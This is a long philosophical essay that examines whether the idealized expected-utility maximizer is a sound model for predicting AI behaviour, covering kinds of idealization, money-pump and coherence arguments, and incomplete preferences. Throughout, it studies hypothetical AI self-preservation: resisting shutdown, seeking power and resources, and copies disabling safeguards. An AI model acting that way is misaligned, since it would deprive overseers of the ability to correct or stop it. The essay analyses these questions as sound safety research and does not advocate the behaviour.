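McMullin wrote about distortions that scientists intend to remove, but scientists also keep some distortions on purpose. Physicists still use the ideal gas law, for example, although van der Waals published a more accurate equation long ago. If the utility maximizer is a distortion worth keeping, demanding corrections to it is a mistake, and its defenders have to justify it without promising to correct it later.

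In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg observed that thirty years of philosophical work had produced many accounts of idealization but little agreement. He sorted idealizations by purpose into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models kinds. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that each kind has its own justification. Knuuttila and Morgan point out that philosophers distinguish such kinds largely by whether de-idealization is desirable.

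### Weisberg's three kinds

McMullin described Galilean idealization, which is justified only because the problem is too hard to solve without it. It is no longer justified once better mathematics or faster computers make the problem solvable.

Minimalist idealization makes an explanation clearer. Weisberg describes minimalist models as including "only the core causal factors which gave rise to the phenomenon". For example, real gas molecules are not perfect spheres, but Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, uses an argument from the philosopher Michael Strevens to explain that their true shapes make no difference to Boyle's law. Including their true shapes would complicate the explanation without improving it.

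A minimalist still has to show that the missing details don't matter. Rice quotes the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it would barely change the predicted effect. To apply this criterion, somebody has to make the correction at least once or have a theory that predicts the result.

In multiple-models idealization, scientists use several models that contradict one another and don't expect any of them to become the full account. They do this because a modeller usually can't make one model as general, precise and realistic as possible at once. In *The Diverse Aims of Science*, Potochnik gives the example of climate researchers, who make predictions by comparing many models with competing assumptions, although none of the models represents the causes accurately.

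Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, criticizes Weisberg's scheme, arguing that its minimalist category is too minimal and that its multiple-models category misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run many models together. The categories are still useful for thinking about AI, because a defender of the maximizer has to prove something different under each one. No published source seems to have applied them to the maximizer in arguments about AI, so the readings that follow extend Weisberg's scheme.

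### What a defender of the maximizer has to show

If the maximizer is a Galilean idealization, people use it because they can prove theorems about it, and they plan to replace its false assumptions one at a time. They then have to carry out that plan, using any of the comparisons that Luo and Chua describe (within a family of models, across families, or against measurements).

It is hard to know which correction to make. Sommerfeld knew to add relativity to Bohr's atom because physicists already had that theory. Someone who drops the assumption that an agent always picks the best option has to decide how the agent goes wrong instead, and that decision can change the prediction about shutdown. An agent that chooses at random one time in ten will still protect its off switch most of the time, but an agent whose only fault is that it never thinks about the off switch won't protect it at all.

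On a minimalist reading, the details of expected utility don't matter, and the maximizer is just the simplest agent that pursues a goal. Omohundro's one-sentence argument about staying switched on comes close to this reading. A defender of this reading has to show that goal pursuit explains resistance to shutdown, with evidence that goal-pursuing systems resist shutdown even when they are inconsistent and short of computing power, and that similar systems without goals don't.

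To resist shutdown, a system needs more than skill at pursuing a goal. It also has to consider what happens to it in the wider world. A strong chess program pursues checkmate with more skill than any person, yet it does nothing to stop someone closing its window, because it searches only through positions on the board. A minimal model that included this wider awareness would cover fewer systems, but it would probably still cover the ones people worry about, such as agents that operate computers for days at a time.

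A language model might also resist shutdown in a test because it learned from stories in which machines resist. Experimenters could distinguish this cause from pursuit of the task by varying the test. Making the scenario sound less like fiction should affect a model that is imitating those stories, whereas changing whether shutdown would really stop the task should affect a model that is pursuing the task.

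If the maximizer is one of several models, its defender has to say, before seeing the answers, which questions it is good for. Other models might treat a language model as an imitator of human text, or as a bundle of habits that training rewarded. One could use the maximizer to study incentives, such as which safeguards a system would benefit from disabling if it cared only about its task, and the imitator model to predict how a system will respond to a strange prompt. The maximizer would then help engineers find weak points but not estimate how likely a system is to exploit them.

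Agreement between models counts as evidence too. The ecologist Richard Levins described this kind of robustness analysis in 1966 and thought it could show whether a result depends on the essentials of a model or on its simplifications. But the models have to differ in the disputed assumption. Three models that all give the agent one stable goal can't show that a conclusion holds for agents without one. According to Potochnik, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova deny that agreement among idealized models can establish a causal mechanism.

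### The maximizer as a standard for choice

Many decision theorists treat the utility maximizer as a norm for choice, not a description of real agents. Aronowitz notes in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, introduced his ideal agent to find "criteria for deciding among possible courses of action". Read this way, the maximizer can't misrepresent real agents because it doesn't represent them. Someone who violates the norm has chosen badly but hasn't refuted it, just as someone who adds up a bill wrongly hasn't refuted arithmetic.

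We can't predict what an agent will do from a norm alone. Suppose that a rational agent with a certain goal would resist shutdown. To conclude that a particular AI system will resist, we also have to assume that it has that goal, since the axioms don't specify what to want, and that it complies with the norm, at least in choices about shutdown. People usually support the second assumption with money-pump arguments, in which an inconsistent agent accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off. But an agent won't necessarily be consistent just because it would do better that way.

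Aronowitz describes a habit that makes this gap easy to miss. Some researchers who study human reasoning favour theories on which people are rational, and she recalls one asking whether a theory explains a behaviour if it doesn't explain why the behaviour is rational. She objects that this preference is illegitimate in a debate about how rational humans are. The same objection applies to AI. Any behaviour fits some goal, so finding a goal that makes a chatbot's odd answer sensible is not evidence that the chatbot has that goal.

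### Changing the reading to avoid a test

| Reading | Why use a false or ideal agent? | Should someone remove the distortion? | What a defender has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galilean | The mathematics is manageable | Yes, step by step | That the predictions hold up as corrections go in |
| Minimalist | It isolates the cause | No | That goal pursuit makes the difference and the rest doesn't |
| One of several models | Each model suits some questions | No | Which questions this one suits |
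| Norm | It sets a standard for choosing | There is none to remove | That real systems comply, and what their goals are |

Each of these readings is reasonable, but switching between them in the middle of an argument is a problem. Suppose a critic points out that a chatbot's preferences change with the wording of the question. A defender replies that the maximizer is a first approximation and that later models will allow for inconsistency. When the critic asks what the later models predict, the defender says that such details don't matter, because the argument only needs a system that pursues goals. The critic then presents a system that pursues goals and lets people switch it off. The defender now calls the maximizer one useful way of looking at AI among others and, when the critic asks what it is useful for, says that any system that departed from it would be irrational.

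Any of these replies could be right, but the defender has never had to back one up, and evidence that should have counted against at least one reading has counted against none. Choosing a reading for each prediction beforehand would prevent this, and different predictions can use different readings. Perhaps shutdown resistance needs only goal pursuit, which would suit a minimalist reading, while Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its 32 paperclips only because it maximizes exactly. A claim about how many resources an agent would use would then have to hold up once the idealization is corrected.

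Critics can also cheat, by treating a minimalist argument as if it were meant to give a realistic picture of a neural network. A list of the ways networks differ from maximizers is an objection to such an argument only if the critic shows that one of the differences changes the conclusion.

### Distortions that scientists can't remove

Some philosophers think that certain idealizations are false but cannot be removed. Robert Batterman's main example, which Rice reports, is the assumption of infinitely many particles in models of boiling. When water boils, its properties change abruptly. To represent this change, physicists need a function with a jump or a sharp corner, but the relevant functions are smooth for any finite number of particles. Batterman argues that physicists therefore need the false assumption to explain boiling in a real kettle, which contains finitely many particles.

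Rice thinks the same is true of many of the best models in science, including the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, $A_1$ and $A_2$, which make up shares $p$ and $q$ of the gene pool. In every later generation, the possible pairs will occur in the proportions

$$p^2\,(A_1A_1), \qquad 2pq\,(A_1A_2), \qquad q^2\,(A_2A_2).$$

If the shares are 60% and 40%, the pairs make up 36%, 48% and 16% of the population. The result assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no mutation, selection or migration. The model therefore distorts factors that matter to how most real populations evolve, and its mathematics doesn't work without the false assumptions. Rice concludes that nobody can split such a model, as a minimalist must, into a true part about what matters and a false part about what doesn't.

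The maximizer looks similar, because its mathematics depends on assumptions such as completeness. So a defender might say its distortions are permanent too.

But Rice doesn't think permanence alone justifies an idealization. He thinks a thoroughly distorted model can still be informative if it and the real system belong to the same universality class, a group of systems that behave alike at large scales but work differently at small ones. He develops the idea in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* as an alternative to calling the distortions harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other philosophers doubt whether a model can explain anything this way without sharing some features with its target.

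Even if Rice is right, someone has to show that the model and the real system belong to the same class. Physicists can do this for fluids because they have measured many different fluids near their critical points and found the same pattern. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that systems with very different designs and training come to behave alike, and like maximizers, as they grow more capable. Today's leading language models would be a poor sample because they share much of their design and training text.

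Boiling also differs from power-seeking in that people had seen it long before anyone explained it, so physicists could accept a false assumption in the explanation without doubting that water boils. Nobody has yet seen what much more capable AI systems will do. When someone uses the maximizer to forecast that they will seek power, the model is the reason to expect that behaviour at all, so a distortion that nobody can remove is a serious weakness.

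### Distortions that scientists choose to leave in

Potochnik (2014), in *Idealization and the Limits of Science*, calls idealizations "rampant and unchecked" in science, but doesn't mean this as a criticism. Because the world is complicated and human minds are limited, a distorted model can reveal a pattern that would be hard to see in the detail of an accurate one. Elgin illustrates this with Potochnik's example of a dripping tap. As a drop is about to break off, physicists can treat the water as a one-dimensional line and ignore gravity. This model explains why drops of very different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin adds that a complete calculation for one tap, even if possible, wouldn't reveal this.

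The perfectly rational agent is also one of Potochnik's examples. It lets researchers generalize across many ways of making decisions, and she thinks science aims for this kind of understanding more than for truth.

Potochnik accepts a false assumption only if its distance from the truth is insignificant for the purpose at hand, a condition Gregory Morgan quotes in his review of her 2017 book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*. Biologists can assume an infinite population when they study natural selection, but not when they study genetic drift, the random changes that occur because populations are finite. Potochnik makes the same point with Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from one material into another. The law is exact only for materials that treat light the same way in every direction. In other materials it still helps people understand refraction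 in general, but it won't predict the path of a particular ray.

A forecast about one future AI system is like a prediction about a particular ray. Potochnik accepts that true claims probably serve accurate prediction best, and she warns that we can't expect an idealization that helps us understand something to predict it equally well. Her argument therefore supports using the maximizer to explain why shutdown resistance is a hazard for goal-directed agents in general, but not to forecast that a given system will resist.

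The maximizer has practical uses besides forecasting. Potochnik notes that climate researchers who want to guide policy may focus on the riskiest outcomes instead of the most likely ones. Engineers could similarly treat the maximizer as a worst case when they design an off switch for an AI system. A switch that works against a perfect maximizer with the goal of staying on would probably also work against a less capable agent with the same goal. It could still fail if an erratic system broke it by accident. And because the engineers assume the worst case, their success or failure doesn't show how likely that case is.

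Morgan's review raises an objection that matters for AI. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that some animal traits are side effects of other features, not adaptations. Morgan thinks that modelling a side effect as an optimal solution leads to misunderstanding, where Potochnik might see only a different research interest. She does agree that it is a problem when people mistake an idealization for how the world really is.

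Suppose an AI system resists shutdown as a side effect of the text it was trained on. Developers who modelled the resistance as goal pursuit would look for a goal to change, when they should change the training text.

### Why the rational agent works better for markets

Elgin says that no one comes close to being an economically rational agent, but that economists' models of such agents work because individual departures from rationality cancel out in the aggregate. One person pays too much for a car because she likes the colour, and another walks away from a bargain because he dislikes the dealer. A model with rational buyers can still explain the trend in total sales. Elgin emphasizes that the model won't describe any individual customer.

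Some elementary statistics shows when the cancelling works. Suppose that each of $N$ buyers misjudges the value of a car, that the errors are zero on average, and that their typical size (the standard deviation) is $\sigma$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two buyers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The typical size of the error in the group's average is

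$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}.$$

If 10,000 buyers typically err by \$1,000 each and their errors are unrelated, the average is off by about \$10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about \$500, and adding more buyers hardly helps. The formula also assumes that the errors are centred on the right value, because averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Psychologists have found that people do err in the same direction in some choices, for example when an experiment adds an inferior option to a menu, so the defence has limits in economics too.

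For a single AI system, $N$ is 1, so no errors cancel. Averaging over the system's many choices may not cancel its errors either, because they might not be independent from one choice to the next, and an early mistake can change the situations the system faces later. Some choices, such as whether to disable a safeguard, may matter the first time the system makes them.

Companies also run many copies of the same network. The copies sample their tokens at random, and the resulting differences tend to cancel. But the copies have identical parameters, so they share any systematic errors the network has. Averaging over them gives a good picture of the network's typical behaviour, which could be far from a rational agent's. A market of systems trained in different ways by different developers would be closer to the economists' case, provided their errors were different.

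Cancelling also helps only when the average is what matters. A car maker cares about total sales, so one eccentric buyer has almost no effect. If one copy out of 10,000 disables a safeguard, the good behaviour of the other 9,999 doesn't undo the damage. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing this, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy does it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

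If the copies' choices are strongly correlated instead, then usually no copy does it, but occasionally a great many do it at once. An economist predicting car sales can ignore both possibilities, but someone who has to keep AI systems under control can't.

### Which part of an imperfect agent is its preference?

To compare a real system with the maximizer, we have to decide what in the system counts as a belief or a preference. Aronowitz argues that this is surprisingly hard for imperfect agents. In her example, a diner choosing between eggplant and Xi'an noodles leans slightly towards the eggplant. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and she starts to drift towards the Xi'an noodles. A maximizer with a fixed utility for each dish would never do this, because noticing a third dish wouldn't change how it ranks the first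 two.

The psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues explain this kind of reversal with what Aronowitz calls a structural model. The diner has fixed, consistent utilities but only noisy information about them. Noticing that the Xi'an noodles easily beat another dish gives her some evidence that she values them highly, which can reverse her choice without changing her utilities.

Aronowitz contrasts this with a dispositional model, which she adapts from the philosopher Thomas Icard. In this model, the diner's preferences are her tendencies to favor one option or another when she considers them. Icard illustrates this with the Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up roughly in a bell curve, although nothing in the box represents the curve.

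Aronowitz gives the two models the same mathematics, so they predict the same choices in the same situations. They differ only in what counts as the preference, but that changes how the diner is rational. In the structural model, she has consistent preferences and sometimes acts against them, while in the dispositional model, she always acts on her preferences, but they aren't consistent.

Aronowitz argues that decision theory gives no basis for choosing between the models, because the ideal agent has no inner workings. Its utilities and probabilities only summarize what it would do in each situation. She doubts that brain data would settle the choice either, since researchers would first need a theory of what it takes for something in a brain to represent a preference.

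Language models raise the same problem in a simple form. Suppose a model has to answer A or B, and it answers A in 70 runs out of 100. On the structural view, it prefers A, and the randomness sometimes hides this. On the dispositional view, the 70–30 split is the preference. Now suppose the developers set the software to always take the most probable token, and the model answers A every time. On the structural view, the new setting revealed the model's preference, while on the dispositional view, it changed it.

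The choice of label also affects forecasts. People sometimes expect AI systems to pursue their goals more consistently as they become more capable, which assumes that the systems already have settled goals and lack only the capability to pursue them consistently. If a system has no such goal, any new consistency has to come from somewhere else, such as further training, and its current behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will later pursue. Omohundro's prediction that agents protect their goals has a similar gap when the agent is a neural network. To test it, researchers would have to say which changes to the network's parameters alter its goals and which alter only its beliefs or skills.

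Aronowitz thinks ordinary standards of good explanation settle the extreme cases. If an agent's choices are almost perfectly consistent, a fixed ranking is the simplest explanation. If they are erratic, a hidden ranking that hardly ever affects them explains very little. She places people somewhere in between. Where a particular AI system belongs depends on how consistent its choices are, which researchers can measure.

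## Does training or competition push AI systems towards maximizing utility?

Someone who accepts that today's AI systems are inconsistent can still defend the maximizer model by arguing that systems will come closer to it as they become more capable. The maximizer would then be an ideal limit that meets Laymon's condition. Its predictions about shutdown and resources would become more accurate as AI improved, just as the law of free fall predicts a feather's motion more accurately as air is pumped out of the chamber.

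The usual argument that training or competition pushes AI systems towards maximizing utility is that inconsistent agents lose things they value, and capable agents avoid such losses. Omohundro gave an early version, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, developed it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets out the argument's premises and applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is at least roughly comparable to people at creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks.

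- Exploitability: if an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The exploitability and avoidance premises together imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms, so by the representation theorem it will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. The informativeness premise makes that conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three premises as stated but thinks weaker versions survive.

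### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers.

| Offer | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | A | C | 1 |
| B for C | C | B | 2 |
| A for B | B | A | 3 |

The agent preferred to make every swap, but it now has what it started with and has lost 3. Ten more rounds would cost it another 30. This is a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another strategy, in this case refusing every swap, was better for it in some respect and worse in none.

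Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the money pump with pizza toppings. It also repeats Omohundro's version, in which a traveller with circular preferences among San Francisco, Berkeley and San Jose wastes time on taxi rides. The pump gives no reason to prefer one topping to another, because any of the six ways of ranking three toppings would protect the agent equally well.

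The agent in the table never looks ahead. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers are coming, and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. Once it holds C, it can see that accepting B would lead it to accept A as well, for a total cost of 3. It prefers C to A, so it keeps C. Its preferences are still circular, but it has paid only 1, for something it likes better than what it had. Philosophers have therefore looked for money pumps that also work on agents with foresight. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is a book-length attempt to defend all four axioms with such pumps.

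Yudkowsky also gives a pump for agents that violate independence, based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered \$1 million for certain or a 90% chance of \$5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of \$1 million or a 45% chance of \$5 million, most take the 45% chance. To see why no utility function fits both choices, let \$0 have a utility of 0, \$1 million a utility of 1 and \$5 million a utility of $x$. The two choices require

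$$1 > 0.9x \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45x > 0.5,$$

so $x$ would have to be both below and above 1.11.

To exploit someone with these preferences, the trader shows her a switch that is set to the certain \$1 million and can be moved to the 90% chance of \$5 million. He will toss a coin, and she will get nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, she is choosing between a 50% chance of \$1 million and a 45% chance of \$5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands heads, she has wasted the penny. If it lands tails, she is choosing between a certain \$1 million and a 90% chance of \$5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to where it started.

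In another of Yudkowsky's examples, which involves no trader, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends \$1 million on a transplant that saves one child and turns down a \$100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once he can make no more improvements like this, his choices will fit a single price per life, apart from a few options that are too expensive for what remains of the budget. This is true even if he thinks it is wrong to put a price on life.

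The hospital is a better example than the pizza for predicting AI, because the losses happen without anyone trying to cause them. But the administrator already has one clear goal, so the example shows that an agent with a goal should use its resources consistently, not that a capable system will have a single goal.

### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky presents such examples as glimpses of "a large family of coherence theorems". The argument needs a theorem showing that any agent whose preferences can't be represented by expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), published under the initials EJT, the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none that shows this.

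| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Any connection to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
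| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities above zero | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Yudkowsky's own example of a Dutch book shows how narrow that result is. Someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. She is offered 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. She values the deal at $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 1.04$ apples and accepts it, so she loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands. The example shows that she should fix her probabilities, but it places no limits on what she wants.

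Readers of Thornley's post objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern result is obviously a coherence theorem, and the title invites that objection. Thornley replied that people can use the term "coherence theorem" as they like, but that on any reading the premise is either false or too weak to support the conclusion. He is right about the logic, but it is less clear how many people he refutes. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", so his case depends on how good those arguments are.

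Satisfying the axioms also may not prevent dominated choices. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports a proof that Savage's axioms conflict with avoiding dominated options when the world has a countably infinite number of possible states. For example, suppose a machine picks a whole number. Savage's axioms require an agent to give each number a probability of zero, although some number is certain to come up. The agent is then offered a free ticket with a utility of 1 if the number is 1, a half if it is 2, a third if it is 3, and so on. The ticket always has positive utility, but the agent is certain that the number will exceed a million, or any other limit, so the ticket's expected utility is zero and the agent is indifferent between taking it and leaving it. A real machine can distinguish only finitely many states, so this is a smaller problem for AI than for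 the claim that satisfying the axioms is equivalent to avoiding loss.

Bales finds a more practical gap in the case for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Such an agent will pay a penny to avoid a 0.001% risk of C, just as it would to avoid a 10% risk. That is odd, but the penny does remove the risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss.

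Someone might design an AI that violates continuity by having it treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Bales doubts that a con artist could make much from such an AI, because if he asked it for £100 to prevent infinite suffering, it would consider whether he was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere. Bales suggests that we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, which would make it a modest idealization.

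### Incomplete preferences and a rule about past choices

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Thornley distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. An agent indifferent between two pots of \$10 will take the first if someone adds a dollar to it. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps.

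A money pump is supposed to exploit such an agent as follows. The agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has preferential gaps between A and B and between B and A−. Starting with A, it may swap A for B, since it has no preference against doing so, and then swap B for A− for the same reason. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

The agent might make both swaps, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up A for B, it then refuses A−, because A− is worse than A. This rule protects it from every money pump of this kind.

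Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if the remaining option, Z, were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw only options worse than X would have kept X.

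John Wentworth suggested that agents with gaps in their preferences should trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. This rule stops the pump above, but it can also make an agent miss improvements. If a trader offers B for A and then A+, a better version of A, for B, the agent refuses the first trade and never gets A+.

Gustafsson rejects rules like Thornley's because of a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen after it. The principle is attractive because if a seller turned down £310,000 for her house and £300,000 is now the best she will ever get, her earlier refusal is no reason to refuse again. But Thornley's rule won't make a far-sighted agent refuse the £300,000, because it uses the memory of past offers only where the agent's preferences don't settle the choice.

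The same principle applies to the money pump based on Allais's puzzle. Someone who decides in advance to move the switch once, and sticks to that plan after the coin lands, pays one penny for the gamble she wanted and loses nothing else. This requires her to treat the certain million differently because of how she came to face it. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable. So the central dispute about completeness and independence is whether capable agents will ignore their own history when they choose, and it is hard to see why they must. An AI agent with a long record of its past actions is well placed to take that history into account.

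Observers can sometimes distinguish an agent following Thornley's rule from one with complete preferences, although one reader objected that the two will look the same from outside and that this is all that matters for prediction. Suppose an agent with gaps in its preferences may keep either the egg or the album on Monday, and keeps the egg. On Tuesday it may swap the egg for the album or keep the egg and receive a dollar, and it takes the album. It has broken no rule, and no outcome available to it was better than the one it got. Yet no complete ranking on which an extra dollar is always an improvement fits both choices, since the egg would have to be at least as good as the album and the album at least as good as the egg plus a dollar.

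Another reader pointed out that remembering rejected options takes resources, and that a sheep can't protect itself from a wolf by refusing to be eaten. Both points are fair, but maximizing expected utility also takes resources, and complete preferences wouldn't help the sheep either. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes because he treats preferences as just dispositions to choose, but he doesn't work out why that would make it succeed.

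The dispute bears directly on whether an AI would resist shutdown. Suppose an AI had no preference between being switched off today and being switched off next year, and adding a small cost or benefit to either option didn't create one. It would then have no reason to give anything up to change the date. Thornley later proposed designing AI with incomplete preferences so that it doesn't resist shutdown.

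### Is avoiding exploitation worth the cost?

Bales accepts that developers will work hard to make AGI competent, that the market will favour competent systems, and that AI will help improve AI. He doubts that this will remove every exploitable preference, partly because successful institutions have kept some.

A company board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. If Alice ranks Z above X above Y, Bob ranks X above Y above Z, and Carol ranks Y above Z above X, then the board prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob's votes), Y to Z (Bob and Carol's), and Z to X (Carol and Alice's). Companies with boards like this survive fierce competition, so either nobody exploits them much or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses. Boards also keep minutes and seldom reopen decisions, which protects them in much the same way as Thornley's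 rule protects an agent with gaps in its preferences.

Intelligence might even make consistency harder, since an agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to reconcile. Bales cites work suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the expected-utility axioms than humans do.

Exploitable preferences harm an AI only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them, and has what the AI wants. Someone who wanted to cheat an AI could lie to it or threaten it instead, and satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory doesn't protect against either. The work of making an AI perfectly consistent could instead go into making it better at finance, which would probably save it more money. Acting exactly like an expected-utility maximizer in a detailed model of the world also requires an unrealistic amount of computation.

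Bales concludes that the downsides of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He accepts the weaker premise that pressure towards competence will push AGI closer to maximizing expected utility than it would otherwise be, mostly in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. He doesn't say how close, and it would be difficult to know in advance.

Yudkowsky replies that a machine need not be perfectly consistent to look coherent to people. If it is much more capable than they are, its remaining inconsistencies will be too subtle for them to notice. That may be true, but people who can't see an agent's mistakes can't necessarily see what it is aiming at either. An amateur who can't find the errors in a grandmaster's chess can still predict that the grandmaster will win, because the amateur knows the aim of chess. People don't have that knowledge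 about an AI system whose goals are in question.

### Selection by markets and by the agent itself

Markets remove more inconsistency when the losses it causes are easier to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose two AI trading systems are equally good, except that one loses 1% of its funds a year to inconsistent trades, and luck changes a system's result by about 15% in a typical year. After $T$ years, inconsistency has cost roughly $T$ per cent, while luck has moved the result by roughly $15\sqrt{T}$ per cent. The loss exceeds the effect of luck only after 225 years, whereas a loss of 30% a year would exceed it within months.

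Developers can detect smaller differences between systems than the market can, because they can run two versions on the same task thousands of times and keep the better one. But they can select only for what they test. A coding assistant will lose customers if it keeps undoing its own changes, but not if it ranks two novels differently on Monday and Tuesday. This selection should make systems consistent within the jobs people pay for, without putting pressure on their preferences about anything else.

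Omohundro argued that AI systems would become coherent through self-improvement, by finding and removing their own irrationalities. Bales thinks it is unclear whether AGI will modify itself in this way, and instead considers an AGI that helps to train its successor. Suppose that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will spend resources to get A instead of C, which its predecessor will regard as worse than wasteful because it prefers C. So an inconsistent AGI that cares about outcomes, whoever brings them about, has a reason not to build a consistent successor. Whether that reason outweighs the losses from being money-pumped depends on how often the AGI expects to meet a trader.

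Omohundro argued that AI agents will protect their goals and also repair their inconsistencies. These predictions conflict when the inconsistency is in the goal itself, because repairing it changes the goal the agent is supposed to protect. They are compatible when the inconsistency is only a mistake in pursuing a settled goal, like an arithmetic error in a budget.

Reflection might also lead an agent away from the axioms. The person in the Allais pump wants her future self to leave the switch alone after the coin lands. If she could rewrite her own dispositions, she might make herself keep to that plan, which would preserve the preferences that violate independence. *On The Independence Axiom* similarly suggests that the agents most stable under reflection may be ones that violate the axiom.

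### Any behaviour maximizes something

All of this assumes that we know what an agent's preferences are about. Bales gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. These trades look like a money pump, but the agent got what it wanted for its three pennies if it valued a banana at the time of the first trade, a carrot at the time of the second and an apple at the time of the third.

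The trick works for any behaviour, as Ortega and colleagues observed, so the informativeness premise fails if utilities can be assigned to whole histories. The AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah used this to argue that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point and adds that the arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices could thwart their preferences.

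The triviality problem also weakens the money-pump argument. A reader told Thornley that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour. Thornley replied by describing an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is wasting money and may stop, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it is making no mistake and will carry on. We can't predict whether it will stop without saying what its preferences are about.

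A defender therefore has to restrict the utility function before making the argument. One way is to let utility depend only on the final outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this by assigning value to the state at some final time, in a world where the present state and action completely determine the next state. Coherence then rules out some behavior. If an agent can reach the same two final states from two different starting points, but chooses one state from the first starting point and the other from the second, no strict ranking of final states fits its choices.

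But an agent that violates such a restriction may care about something else. An assistant that refuses to read a user's private mail, even when doing so would finish the job sooner, looks wasteful if we count only finished jobs, but its choices are consistent if we also count how it does the job. Nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, and it will never prefer an outcome that requires reading the mail. So a defender of the idealization can choose a class of utility functions broad enough that capable agents are sure to fit it, or one narrow enough to support predictions, but needs a separate argument to show that capable agents fit the narrow class.

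Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a pressure on agents to become goal-directed. This is plausible for an agent that already wants certain outcomes but pursues them badly. For example, an administrator who wants to save lives but wastes his budget would save more lives if he stopped wasting it. It is less plausible for a system that has no such wants, and we can predict the administrator's behaviour mostly because we know he wants to save lives.

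Bales reaches much the same view. He suggests studying current techniques to learn what goals AGI is likely to have, or arguing that successful agents will have fairly simple utility functions. If these functions are also broad in scope, for example valuing every chess game won at any time and place, the agents would seek resources and survival. But he wonders whether someone who knew all that would still need expected utility. He recommends using it alongside other models, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness, which amounts to multiple-models idealization, though he doesn't call it that.

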